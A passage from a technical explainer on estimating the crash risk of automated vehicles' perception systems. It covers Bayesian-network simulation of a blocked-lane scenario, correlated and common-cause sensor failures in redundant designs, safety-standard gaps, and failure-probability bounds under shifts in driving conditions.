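Engineers can therefore estimate each factor from a different source. For example, they need data on mass and vehicle type together, but not on mass and detection distance together. Variables can also share a parent. Rain shortens detection distances and lengthens braking distances, so a model that treated these distances as independent would underestimate how often late detection occurs on a slippery road.

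*Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the choice of diagram can affect a risk calculation. It models a two-sensor perception system, with invented but plausible data, as a fault tree and as a Bayesian network. In the tree, the system could not fail without dense traffic, so removing dense traffic removed all the risk. The network included slightly imperfect gates and links between the conditions, and in it removing dense traffic cut the risk by a factor of only 3.6.

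To simulate an encounter in the blocked lane, the computer draws the variables without parents first and then works along the arrows. Once it has the detection distances, the rest is physics. Each channel calculates a safe distance,

safe distance = v²/(2a) + v × reaction time + margin,

where v is the car's speed and a is its braking deceleration, 7 metres per second squared. A channel requests braking at this distance, or on detection if that comes later. The car brakes once two of the three channels request it, and hits the obstacle at

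collision speed = √(v² − 2a × distance left for braking).

The table follows one encounter, with invented values that include a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and a margin of 1 metre.

| Variable | Source | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Type of stopped vehicle | Fleet data | Car |
| Speed and intrusion | Fleet data for cars | 60 km/h, 1.2 m |
| Mass of stopped vehicle | Data on cars' masses | 1,500 kg |
| Detection distances | Test track | 50 m, 22 m, 18 m |
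| Position error when braking | Control system data | 0.5 m |
| Distance left for braking | 22 − 8.3 − 0.5 | 13.2 m |
| Collision speed | √(16.7² − 14 × 13.2) | 9.7 m/s (35 km/h) |

At 40 km/h, the same detections would have been early enough, and the car would have stopped half a metre short.

The injury risk depends on how abruptly each vehicle changes speed. If the automated car weighs 2,300 kilograms, this collision slows it by 14 km/h and pushes the stopped car forward at 21 km/h. The automated car would slow by 31 km/h if it hit a 20-tonne truck instead. Formulas fitted to accident data convert each change of speed into an injury probability. The network combines the two probabilities with the OR-gate formula, since an injury in either vehicle counts.

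### Seven times over the limit

With 100,000 simulated encounters, the average probability of a severe or fatal injury was 5.6 in 100,000, with a 95% margin of 1.1 that covers only sampling noise. Multiplying by the frequency of encounters gives

5.6 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.02 = 1.12 × 10⁻⁶ per hour,

or one injury in about 890,000 hours. This single situation exceeds the limit for the whole car 7.5 times, which Werling and colleagues round to an order of magnitude. If it were allowed a tenth of the limit, its risk would have to fall 75-fold.

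The simulation averages injury probabilities instead of drawing a yes-or-no injury outcome for each person. Using yes-or-no outcomes would take about 18 times as many samples to reach the same margin of error.

Complete misses account for little of the calculated risk. If the channels failed independently at the estimated rates, two would both miss the vehicle in about 1.1 in 100,000 encounters. Even if every such encounter led to a severe injury, these injuries would make up only a fifth of the total. The rest must come from encounters in which at least two channels detected the vehicle, but too late. A fault tree containing only complete misses would have left out most of the risk.

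### How the engineers found a better speed limit

Sensitivity analysis measures how much each input contributes to the result. A global analysis compares the inputs and outputs of all the simulated encounters, while a local one changes an input slightly and recalculates the risk. In the example, scatter plots of the simulated encounters show that the car's speed dominates the risk and more precise control of the brakes would hardly help. A faster car needs more distance to stop, and it travels further while the software checks that a detection is not a false alarm.

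The engineers reject shortening the check, which would cause more false braking, and lowering the system's top speed, which would make it available too rarely. In the fleet data, vehicles stop between lanes because the neighbouring lane is congested, so the engineers instead limit how much faster the car may drive than the traffic beside it. They use local analysis to choose a limit that brings the risk within budget and keeps the system available. The paper gives neither the limit nor the recalculated risk.

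Sensitivity analysis can also mislead, because an input that accompanies failures does not necessarily cause them. In another invented example from Gansch and colleagues, a camera detects objects better in bright scenes only because brightness and weather are related. In any given weather, brightness makes detection worse. An engineer who brightened the images because of this correlation would raise the miss rate from 5.5% to 5.66%, while aiming for medium brightness would lower it to 5.39%. In the blocked lane, speed enters the stopping equations directly, so reducing it is a safer choice.

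The example makes a good case for calculating risk before release because it exposes a fault in how the car drives, which no test of a detector's miss rate would reveal, and leads to a remedy that needs no better sensors. Sensitivity analysis also shows which assumptions need more data. Werling and colleagues advise starting with cautious assumptions and replacing those that add most to the estimated risk. In their experience, the estimate falls steadily during development but sometimes rises when real data replace an early assumption, which means some early assumptions were not cautious enough.

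### What the calculation takes as given

The final injury rate is an estimate that depends on several assumptions:

- **The list of situations is complete.** Werling and colleagues know of no screening method that can guarantee this.
- **The other parts work.** The example assumes that the voting and braking logic behaves as specified and ignores errors in locating the lane. As in aviation, software faults get no failure probability.
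- **The channels fail independently once the modelled conditions are known.** BMW's reasons are that the sensors work on different principles and that their networks learned from separate data.
- **The test track resembles the road.** Staged obstacles must be as hard to detect as real ones, and no important condition may be missing from the experiments.
- **Past traffic resembles future traffic.** The encounter rate comes from cars already on the road, not from the automated car.
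- **Small intrusions are harmless.** The simulation counts a collision only if the stopped vehicle intrudes by at least 1 metre. But a car 1.95 metres wide in the centre of a 3.5-metre lane has less than 0.8 metres on either side, so it could hit vehicles that the simulation ignores.
- **Average failure probabilities are good enough.** Replacing the three estimates with their separate 95% upper bounds (0.30%, 0.47% and 0.63%) would raise the chance that two independent channels both miss the vehicle about sixfold.

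The result is therefore not an upper confidence bound, even if every other assumption holds. The paper reports that the cars on the road performed within expected norms, but gives no figures.

### What the standards leave open

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the main safety standards for such systems. Werling and colleagues argue that these standards do not explain how to turn a limit for the vehicle into limits for its components.

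ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. It classifies each hazard by how often the situation arises, whether people can control it and how severe the harm would be. These ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, which sets how rigorous development must be. The blocked lane gets level B, at which the standard does not require a failure calculation even for random hardware faults. The standard also calls for engineers to resolve every error they find, which is impossible for a learned detector.

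ISO 21448 covers harm from systems that work as built but perform inadequately, such as a camera that overlooks a pedestrian. Werling and colleagues say that it calls for dividing the vehicle's limit among components but stays vague about how to do so, and barely mentions simulation and sensitivity analysis. This is only partly fair. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, describe a formula in one of its annexes:

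acceptable failure rate = acceptable harm rate / (P(exposed) × P(not controllable) × P(severe)).

BMW's first step follows the same logic. Another part of the annex adopts the method of Vaicenavicius and colleagues, which sums the separate error probabilities of component tests. A third part covers redundant channels that share no failure modes.

The criticism is stronger for the steps below the vehicle level. The standard's example gives no confidence levels for the probabilities the formula needs, and these probabilities may depend on how the automated car itself drives. In *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving*, Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer (2023) found that an earlier version of the standard listed conditions that can impair perception but gave no concrete method for modelling them. Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways to reduce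 road testing, including simulated driving, and concluded that all had substantial gaps and none could fully replace road testing.

ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI components, but Werling and colleagues point out that it assumes someone has already translated the vehicle's limit into error rates for those components. An engineer who needs a permissible miss rate for a camera network therefore has to get it from another source.

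All three documents are under revision. In March 2026, ISO closed comments on a working draft of the first part of ISO 26262, which still covers only malfunctions. In July, it began studying a working draft to replace the 2022 edition of ISO 21448. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, remains available, but ISO decided in February 2026 to revise it. In October, ISO registered the first part of a full series of standards on AI safety in road vehicles, which will define terms and concepts. A technical report on applying ISO/PAS 8800 to automotive use cases has been in preparation since June, according to *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, a project page of the German standards body DIN.

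## What happens to the estimate when perception errors occur together?

If a detector misses an object in 1% of frames, and the misses are independent, the chance of missing it in 20 consecutive frames is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. Now suppose that after each miss, the detector misses the next frame too with probability 0.9. The overall miss rate can still be 1%, but the chance of 20 misses in a row becomes

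0.01 × 0.9¹⁹ = 0.00135,

or about 1 in 740.

Most of the very small probabilities in this field come from multiplying larger probabilities, so they depend on how errors in different frames or sensors are related. For example, Innes and Ramamoorthy's estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ comes from a simulator that samples misses independently for each frame once it has set the model's 14 inputs.

If p is the miss rate and r is the chance that a miss in one frame is followed by a miss in the next, the chance of missing the object in all of k given consecutive frames is p × r^(k−1). With p = 1% and k = 20, r must be below about 0.53 to keep failures under one in 20 million demands. Engineers can estimate r only from recordings in which the object is labelled in consecutive frames.

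### Twelve images of one sign

Pai's aircraft system confirms a No Entry sign if it detects the sign in at least 6 of 12 images. If it misses the sign in each image with probability 0.1, and the misses are independent, it fails to confirm 5 signs in 100,000. The limit is 20 in 100,000. The table shows how the failure rate changes if detections succeed or fail together in groups of neighbouring images, which are taken a tenth of a second apart, while the miss rate per image stays the same.

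| Images that succeed or fail together | Chance of missing the sign | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None (all independent) | 0.00005 | 0.25 |
| Pairs | 0.0013 | 6 |
| Groups of three | 0.0037 | 18 |
| All 12 | 0.1 | 500 |

Complete agreement is not even the worst case. On average, 1.2 of the 12 images are misses. If a share F of signs have at least 7 misses each, those signs alone contribute 7F to the average, so F can be as high as 1.2/7, or 17%. This is an application of Markov's inequality:

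P(at least k misses in n images) ≤ np/k.

Very little dependence is enough to invalidate the limit. Suppose the misses are independent except for a few signs that the detector misses in every image, perhaps because of glare. For the limit to hold, those signs can make up at most 1.5 in every 10,000 signs, at which point they would account for only about 0.15% of all missed images.

Pai assumes that errors are independent only when setting the requirements, and leaves verification to be done on correlated data. Pai argues that a detector's random behaviour lies between always being right and always being wrong, so a detector that meets the requirements will meet the safety objective. This conclusion holds for the limit per sign but not for the miss rate per image, as the last row of the table shows. Verification therefore has to count whole approaches to signs, so the calculation from single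 images no longer reduces the testing needed.

### Why misses persist

Whether errors cluster depends on what causes them. Salay and colleagues give the example of a car waiting to turn left while its detector repeatedly misjudges the position of an oncoming car. If rain disturbs the measurements, they consider it reasonable to treat each error as independent. If the error comes from how the oncoming car's surface reflects light, it will recur in every frame because the surface does not change.

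Motro and Ghosh (2019) show in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* that the same issue affects the software inside the vehicle. Tracking software usually assumes that misses are independent. In one recording, a laser-based detector missed a car for three frames in a row, probably because the car was distant and its black surfaces absorbed the laser light. Before the misses, the tracker had calculated a 99.9% probability that the car existed. If misses are independent and occur in 5% of frames, three in a row should lower that probability to 11%.

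Motro and Ghosh instead give each object a hidden state, "detectable" or "not detectable", which changes as a Markov chain. With their example settings, an undetectable car stays undetectable in the next frame with a probability of about 0.525, so three misses in a row are about 55 times as likely as under independence. The tracker then still assigns a probability of 87.5% to the car being there. On ten recorded scenes, the change raised a standard tracking score only from 73.4 to 74.7 with a simple detector and from 86.4 to 86.6 with a stronger one. But those scores average over thousands of ordinary frames, so they are weak evidence about rare long gaps in detection.

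A test that scores frames one at a time cannot distinguish a detector that misses each car in 5% of its frames from one that misses the same 5% of cars in every frame. Salay and colleagues' calculation for a stopped car ahead assumes the first kind. For ordinary scenes, they put the miss rate at no more than 6.7% and the chance of a crash at 0.00115% per approach. With the second kind, the vehicle would hit up to 6.7% of stopped cars, nearly 6,000 times as many. They propose a separate formula for unusual-looking cars.

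Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, reuse this safety argument for a camera-based detector without assuming that errors are independent. They count every dangerous missed frame as a crash, which gives a bound of 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ per frame, compared with Salay and colleagues' 2.2 × 10⁻⁷. The detectors and data differ, so the gap does not measure the effect of dependence alone. Salvi and colleagues' cautious bound allows for a crash in up to 23% of approaches to a stopped car, so it is far too weak to support a release.

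### Three sensors and a vote

Engineers hope that a second sensor will see what the first one misses. In BMW's blocked-lane example from *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, the three sensor channels missed the obstacle 0, 1 and 2 times in 1,000 encounters, which gave estimated failure probabilities of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. The car fails to brake if at least two channels miss the obstacle. If they fail independently, the chance of this is

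p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁵,

or about 1 in 91,000. Werling and colleagues point out that reaching the same estimate by testing the whole system would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure. The design and its assumptions thus reduce the testing a hundredfold.

That entire saving depends on assuming that the channels fail independently, and the 1,000 encounters provide almost no evidence that they do. Even if no two channels failed together in those encounters, the rule of three would bound the chance of a joint failure only at about 3 in 1,000. The individual misses add little evidence because the second channel missed the obstacle only once, giving one chance to see whether the third would miss it too. If the third channel failed in 95% of the encounters in which the second did, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no joint failure.

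Another reason for doubt is that, as Werling and colleagues note, radar and lidar software sometimes struggles to distinguish stationary objects from the background, so both may miss the same object. The obstacle in this example is a stationary vehicle, and they respond by measuring each channel's performance with one, which they describe as an important first step. This removes the dependence that comes from mixing moving and stationary objects, but not the dependence that arises if some stationary vehicles are harder than others for both sensors to detect.

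Even the figure that assumes independent errors is 22 times the example's limit of 5 in 10 million for failing to react. To meet that limit, three equally good, independent channels would each have to miss at most one vehicle in about 2,450.

### Six channels on a freight train

Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, rely much more heavily on independence. They consider a freight train that travels at up to 120 km/h with nobody on board. Its obstacle detection must not fail dangerously more than once in ten million hours. They conclude that cameras alone could meet this limit.

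The design has three modules with two camera channels each. One channel in each module uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing. A module reports an obstacle if either channel sees one, and the train brakes unless all three modules agree that the track is clear. An obstacle therefore goes unnoticed only if all six channels miss it. (The design has a cost that the calculation leaves out, since a false alarm in any one channel can stop the train.)

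Gleirscher and colleagues assume that each channel misses 4% of obstacles and that the train meets an obstacle, or degraded sensor data, twice a day. The calculation is then:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One module misses an obstacle | 0.04² | 0.0016 |
| Hazard rate with one module | (2/24) × 0.0016 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour |
| All three modules miss it | 0.0016³ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Hazard rate with three modules | (2/24) × 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour |

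The paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour for one module, less than half the value its own inputs imply. The mistake does not affect the final result, which is almost 300 times better than the limit.

At two obstacles a day, a limit of one failure in ten million hours allows 1.2 failures per million obstacles. Each module misses 1,600 per million. The design can therefore tolerate dependence between the modules only if all three share no more than 1.2 of those 1,600 misses, or about 0.075%.

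Dependence between the two channels inside a module matters far less than dependence between modules. If the three modules were independent, the two channels in each could share almost a quarter of their misses and the train would still meet the limit. The result therefore depends mainly on the assumption that the modules do not fail together. Gleirscher and colleagues justify this assumption by requiring the modules to have different training and different image recognition software, but all three modules view the same track through cameras.

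### Can influential pixels show that failures are independent?

Gleirscher and colleagues propose a test for the two channels within a module. The channels have separate cameras, processors, power supplies and wiring to deal with shared hardware faults. Fog, snow and sandstorms can still blind both cameras, but Gleirscher and colleagues set these conditions aside because they expect at least one channel to detect that successive images are identical and shapeless or consist of white noise, and then stop the train. This argument is reasonable for thick fog but weaker for low sun or a dark object on a dark track, where the image still contains plenty of shapes.

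The remaining danger is that the two channels evaluate images in a similar way. To check, engineers show both channels the same images and use an algorithm to find the pixels in each image that were essential to each channel's answer. They then check whether the two sets of pixels are related with a chi-squared test, which compares how often combinations occur with how often they would occur by chance. If the test finds a relationship, the engineers retrain the network or change its structure. If it finds none, Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that the channels' misses are independent and multiply their probabilities.

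Two channels that use different pixels can still fail together. One might recognise a car by its wheels and the other by its roof, yet both could miss a dark car at dusk. The test can also reject a good pair of channels. Two competent detectors should both rely on the pixels that show the obstacle, so those two sets of pixels will move together as the obstacle's position changes from image to image.

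A chi-squared test can also miss a relationship that exists, particularly when the data are sparse. Even a small image has an enormous number of possible pixel patterns, so nearly every combination would occur once or never unless the engineers first grouped the patterns.

Testing the misses themselves would be more direct. With two channels that each miss 4% of obstacles, independence predicts 1.6 joint misses per 1,000 obstacles. About 3,100 independent obstacles would give five expected joint misses, the usual minimum for a chi-squared test. This is practical for two channels, but not for the three modules, where dependence matters most. Showing with 95% confidence that the modules share fewer than 1.2 misses per million obstacles would take 2.5 million obstacles without a shared miss. One train would take about 3,400 years to meet that many, the same time it would take to demonstrate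 the hazard rate by running the train.

The authors note that EN 50129, the European standard for safety-related railway electronics, accepts redundancy as protection only against random hardware faults, not against failures caused by imperfect training. They would therefore seek certification under ANSI/UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that allows such failures in the model.

### Some inputs are hard for everyone

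In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that separately written versions of a program did not fail independently. Software engineers had hoped for independence because it would make a vote among the versions very reliable. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) recounts this result and the theory that Eckhardt and Lee published in 1985. According to that theory, some inputs are hard for everyone, so failures coincide however separately people write the programs.

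The theory has a simple mathematical form. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. Two versions developed separately fail together on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs,

P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the familiar product for independent failures. The second is zero only if every input is equally difficult.

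Applied to the freight train, this has drastic consequences. Suppose that 5% of obstacles are hard and each channel misses 61% of them, while it misses only 1% of the rest. The average miss rate is still 4%:

0.05 × 0.61 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.04.

Suppose also that the six channels are completely independent on any given obstacle. The chance that all six miss is then

0.05 × 0.61⁶ + 0.95 × 0.01⁶ = 0.0026,

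which gives a hazard rate of 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, more than 2,000 times the limit. This is worse than the rate calculated for a single module under independence. No shared code, shared training data or shared wiring is needed to produce it.

*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) proposes a measure of shared errors called "coverage of error". It is 1 minus the proportion of incorrect inferences on each image that all the detectors share, averaged over the test images. A coverage of 1 means that on every image, at least one detector was right wherever another was wrong.

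The measure helps in choosing between combinations of detectors, but a high value can still hide a serious problem. A coverage of 0.999 leaves one shared error in 1,000, whereas the freight train's limit is about one in 800,000. Coverage is also averaged over images, not encounters, so it does not show whether shared errors occur one after another. Finally, it describes an ideal combination that uses a correct output whenever any detector produces one. A real voter lacks the information to do that, and if it reports an obstacle whenever any detector does, it also passes on all their false alarms.

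### Measuring the shared causes

The most informative remedy is to identify a shared cause and test under it. Suppose that heavy spray occurs in 1% of BMW's encounters and raises each channel's miss rate from 0.1% to 10%. The average is 0.2%, as in the example, but the chance that at least two channels miss is

0.01 × 0.028 + 0.99 × 0.000003 = 2.8 × 10⁻⁴,

about 26 times the independent figure. A thousand encounters drawn from ordinary traffic would contain only about ten with spray. If the engineers instead stage 1,000 encounters in spray, they can expect 28 joint failures, which is enough to measure their probability to within about 20%. They no longer need to assume that the channels are independent in spray, because they can count.

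They then multiply this probability by the frequency of spray in traffic. Salay and colleagues suggest taking these frequencies from outside sources, such as weather services for rain and sunlight and sales statistics for vehicle colours. They warn that a condition may be more common in the situations that matter. For example, poor visibility from rain is more common on slippery roads.

A Bayesian network can represent these links, including those that extend beyond perception. Werling and colleagues describe a car that detects a fault in its steering control and brakes to a stop as a precaution. If a slippery road caused the fault, the brakes will also be less effective. Conditioning on causes requires a separate set of tests for each important one and does not account for causes that nobody has identified.

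### Beta factors and copulas

When engineers can't name the shared causes, they can still reserve part of the failure probability for them. The beta-factor model assumes that a share β of each channel's failures comes from a common cause that disables all channels at once, while the rest are independent. For BMW's voter, with an average miss rate of about 0.2%, this gives:

| Assumption | Chance that at least two channels miss |
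|---|---|
| Independent | 1 in 91,000 |
| β = 1% | 1 in 33,000 |
| β = 5% | 1 in 9,100 |
| β = 10% | 1 in 4,800 |
| Worst possible dependence | 1 in 334 |

With β at only 1%, shared failures already account for about two thirds of the total.

Werling and colleagues point out that rare failures make β hard to estimate. To show with 95% confidence that β is below 5%, engineers would need to observe 59 misses by one channel, none of them shared. At a miss rate of 0.2%, that takes about 30,000 encounters. Showing that β is below 0.5%, which would keep shared failures below 1 in 100,000, takes about 300,000 encounters. Testing the whole voter directly would take the same number, because both tests depend on the same joint failures. The beta factor reduces the testing needed only if engineers measure it where misses are common, such as in spray, and have reason to think it also applies elsewhere.

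Copulas, which BMW used to link traffic conditions, also suit errors that vary in degree, such as late detections. Werling and colleagues suggest one for errors that remain correlated after the model accounts for the known conditions. If two sensors each detect an obstacle dangerously late in 1% of encounters, and their delays are independent, both are late in 1 encounter in 10,000. With a Gaussian copula and a correlation of 0.5, both are late in about 13 in 10,000.

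Copulas need far less data than beta factors, because every encounter helps to estimate such a correlation, including those without a failure. A thousand encounters are enough to estimate it to within a few hundredths. The weakness, as in BMW's traffic model, is in the tail. With the same Gaussian copula, if one sensor is late, the other is late 13% of the time when lateness is a 1-in-100 event, but only 5% of the time when it is a 1-in-1,000 event. A real common cause, such as mud across the whole front of the car, can have the opposite effect, making the most extreme errors the most likely to coincide. Ordinary encounters don't show which of these patterns the rarest errors follow.

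### Different sensors and worst-case bounds

Using different types of sensor addresses shared errors in the design rather than in the calculation. Darkness affects a camera but not a radar, and Gleirscher and colleagues suggest adding radar and lidar to the train to reduce its hazard rate. Training each channel on separate data, as BMW did, removes another shared cause. Neither measure makes the channels independent. In the Philadelphia crash, according to Ford, the same circumstances hampered both the radar and the camera. It is fair to claim that diversity reduces the number of shared failures, but engineers still have to measure by how much.

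The alternative is to assume the worst. Markov's inequality also applies to sensors: at least two of BMW's three channels can fail in no more than

(1/1002 + 2/1002 + 3/1002) / 2 = 0.003

of encounters, whatever the dependence between them. This uses the estimated miss rates. With their 95% upper bounds, it rises to 0.007. Counting joint failures directly gives a better result, because 1,000 encounters without one would support a bound of 0.003. For the freight train, all six channels can fail no more often than any one of them, which is 4% of the time. The hazard rate could then be as high as one failure in 300 hours, about 33,000 times the limit.

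Engineers can also combine the two approaches, assuming the worst where they have no evidence and independence where they have a good argument for it. They could treat the train's six camera channels as a single sensor that misses 4% of obstacles, then add a radar whose failures have different causes. If they could justify assuming that the cameras and radar fail independently, the radar could miss at most 3 obstacles in 100,000. By the rule of three, they would need to test the radar on 100,000 obstacles without a miss to show this, compared with 2.5 million for the whole system.

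## What happens when deployment brings a different mix of conditions?

If a detector misses more vehicles in spray, the car becomes more dangerous wherever spray is common. As long as the detector behaves the same way in each condition, the car's failure probability is an average over the conditions it meets:

failure probability = Σ (share of encounters in condition i) × (failure probability in condition i).

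The table applies this formula to an invented car, with all failures given per million encounters.

| Condition | Failure probability | Share in test | Failures in test | Share in deployment | Failures in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1 | 95% | 0.95 | 94% | 0.94 |
| Rain | 10 | 4.9% | 0.49 | 5% | 0.50 |
| Low sun with spray | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.00 | 1% | 10.00 |
| Total | | 100% | 2.44 | 100% | 11.44 |

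Moving one encounter in a hundred to a different condition has raised the failure probability almost fivefold. With a limit of 5 failures per million encounters, the car would pass the test and then fail more than twice as often as allowed in deployment. The rarest condition, low sun with spray, affects the failure probability most. Each additional 0.1 percentage points of it adds one failure per million encounters, while replacing 10 percentage points of clear weather with rain adds only 0.9.

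*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) calls this kind of change covariate shift, in which some inputs become more common and others less common, while the correct answer for each stays the same.

### Reweighting the test results

If engineers know each condition's share in deployment, they can correct the test result without running the test again. They weight each failure by its condition's (share in deployment) / (share in test), as in importance sampling with the test as the proposal. In the example, a failure in clear weather counts as 0.99, one in rain as 1.02 and one in low sun with spray as 10.

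Reweighting corrects the mix but adds no information about rare conditions. A test of one million encounters would contain about 1,000 with low sun and spray, and on average one of those would end in failure. There is a 37% chance that the test would record no failures in that condition, and the reweighted estimate would then miss the source of 87% of failures in deployment. As with shared causes, the remedy is to stage encounters in the rare condition until there are enough failures to count.

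The estimates of each condition's share in deployment must also be accurate. If low sun with spray could make up 0.5% to 2% of encounters, the total lies between 6.4 and 21.4 in a million. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) adds that engineers need to know how the chance of being in a scenario relates to the chance of meeting a triggering condition there. The two can be linked, as in Salay and colleagues' example of poor visibility on slippery roads.

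Sometimes vehicles in service report only summaries of their images, such as how many were dark. *Safety Performance of Neural Networks in the Presence of Covariate Shift* (2023) proposes reshaping the test data to resemble the reported distribution, then measuring the network's safety performance again. This avoids retraining, which the paper describes as problematic for a safety-related component.

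### How driving conditions vary

In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) modelled accidents using recordings of human drivers on multi-lane roads. They divided driving into eight states, according to whether the car was at an intersection, whether it was travelling faster than 15 metres per second, and whether it was braking for a hazard. Cars began braking at high speed 3,111 times between intersections and only 266 times within them. In the model, the same chance of overlooking a hazard therefore caused serious accidents more often between intersections. At low speed, where the model allows only minor accidents, errors at intersections did more harm.

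A detector's contribution to the accident rate therefore depends on the road network. Popov and colleagues expect driving habits to differ between regions and to change over time, partly because automated vehicles will alter traffic. They suggest using their model to predict safety in another country or in future traffic, but acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to estimate all the parameters it needs reliably.

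A vehicle's purpose can also change the mix. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* gives the example of two robots in one hospital that encounter different situations because one cleans and the other delivers medicines. Similarly, a taxi fleet that works mostly at dusk would meet low sun more often than commuters' cars on the same roads. Seasons change the mix too. If low sun with spray made up 0.1% of encounters over the year but 1% in November, the invented car would meet its limit on average and exceed it every November.

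Conditions can change within a single drive. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, define an "operational slice" as a narrow set of conditions, such as dry urban daytime driving at 10 to 15 metres per second with one software version. In their invented log, a car's speed goes from 14.9 to 15.1 and back to 14.9 metres per second over three successive decisions, so the second decision belongs to a different slice from the other two. Their statistical model applies to one slice with a stable mix of inputs. If the log omitted speed, nobody could separate the slices or later reweight the results for a faster road.

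### Bounds when the shares are uncertain

Engineers may not know the mix of conditions in deployment, but they may be able to bound how far it differs from the test mix. Let t be a condition's share of the test, d its share of deployment and f its failure probability. The total failure probability increases by Σ (d − t) × f, summed over all conditions. Three common ways of measuring the difference between the mixes give very different bounds on this sum.

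The total variation distance, TV, is half the sum of |d − t| over all conditions. It equals the share of encounters that would have to change condition to turn one mix into the other. In the worst case, all of them move from a condition where the car never fails to one where it always does. Therefore,

deployment failure probability ≤ test failure probability + TV.

The chi-squared divergence, χ² = Σ (d − t)²/t, penalises large relative changes in rare conditions. Writing the increase as Σ t × (d/t − 1) × f and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

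increase ≤ √(χ² × Σ t × f²) ≤ √(χ² × test failure probability),

where the last step holds because f² is never larger than f. *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift* (2023) bounds a model's error on new data with terms of the same form.

Finally, engineers can cap the ratio d/t. If no condition is more than R times as common in deployment as in the test, no term in the weighted sum can grow more than R times, so

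deployment failure probability ≤ R × test failure probability.

The table gives the results for a tested failure probability of one in ten million and for the weather example. In the weather example, TV is 0.01, χ² is 0.081, the largest ratio is 10, and the true value is 11.4 in a million.

| Limit on the shift | Bound, starting from one in ten million | Bound in the weather example |
|---|---|---|
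| Total variation | 1 in 1,000 (TV = 0.001) | 1 in 100 |
| Chi-squared | 3 in 10,000 (χ² = 1) | 4.5 in 10,000 |
| Ratio | 1 in a million (R = 10) | 24 in a million |

The total variation bound is useless for rare failures because the added term does not shrink as the detector improves. A detector that failed a thousand times less often in the test would still have a bound of 1 in 1,000. To keep the bound below twice the tested value of one in ten million, engineers would have to know the mix to within one encounter in ten million. Measuring the share of even one condition that precisely would take about 25 trillion encounters if the condition occurs half the time. Only the ratio bound falls in proportion to the tested probability. The chi-squared bound falls with the square root of that probability, so a hundredfold improvement in the detector lowers it about tenfold.

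Other familiar measures have the same weakness. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) measures the difference between simulation and reality with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Even when that distance is 0.001, the probability of crossing a failure threshold can be 0.001 higher in reality than in simulation.

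*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), a paper on forecasting rare failures of AI agents, proves a similar result for relative entropy. The proof starts from an exponential distribution and moves a 2/N share of the probability far into the tail. If N is one million and that share moves to a point 10 units past the one-in-a-million level, the relative entropy is below 0.00004, but the probability of reaching that point rises about 44,000-fold, from about 5 in 100 billion to 2 in a million. The two distributions are also very close in Wasserstein distance, another common measure.

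*Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Renyi divergence* (2013) explains that relative entropy gives tight bounds for ordinary probabilities but that rare events call for a generalisation, the Rényi divergence. For any order a greater than 1, Hölder's inequality gives

deployment failure probability ≤ M × (test failure probability)^(1 − 1/a),

where M is the average of (d/t)^a over the test, raised to the power 1/a. At a = 2, the bound depends on the square root of the tested probability, like the chi-squared bound. As a increases, the exponent approaches 1 and M approaches the largest ratio. At a = 10, one in ten million becomes 5 in ten million, multiplied by M.

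*Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues, 2018) found the same problem for small changes in a model's parameters. A standard variance-based bound on relative sensitivity grows as 1 divided by the square root of the event's probability, which is about 3,000 for an event with a probability of one in ten million. Dupuis and colleagues call this bound "rather useless" because they expect the true relative sensitivity to be around 1. They derive bounds from Rényi divergences instead.

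### Limiting the worst condition

All these bounds allow for conditions in which the car always fails. If engineers can show that it fails in at most 1 in 1,000 encounters in every condition, the total variation bound becomes

deployment failure probability ≤ test failure probability + TV × 0.001.

For the weather example, this gives 12.4 in a million, close to the true value of 11.4. The chi-squared bound improves to 16.5 in a million, and both are now tighter than the ratio bound of 24. An additive bound is therefore useful if the worst condition is known and not too dangerous.

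By the rule of three, showing this for one condition takes 3,000 encounters without a failure. Fifty conditions would take 150,000, and somewhat more for 95% confidence in all the limits together. That is a modest number for a simulator and possibly for a test track. But the limit has to hold for every condition that might occur in deployment, including those that nobody thought to test.

### A clean test with the wrong mix

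The rule of three also depends on the mix of conditions. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2017) extends it to tests whose mix differs from that in service. The paper deals with nuclear protection systems, which must shut down a reactor after different kinds of incident. At Sizewell B in Britain, engineers ran 5,000 simulated demands to support a claimed failure probability of 1 in 1,000.

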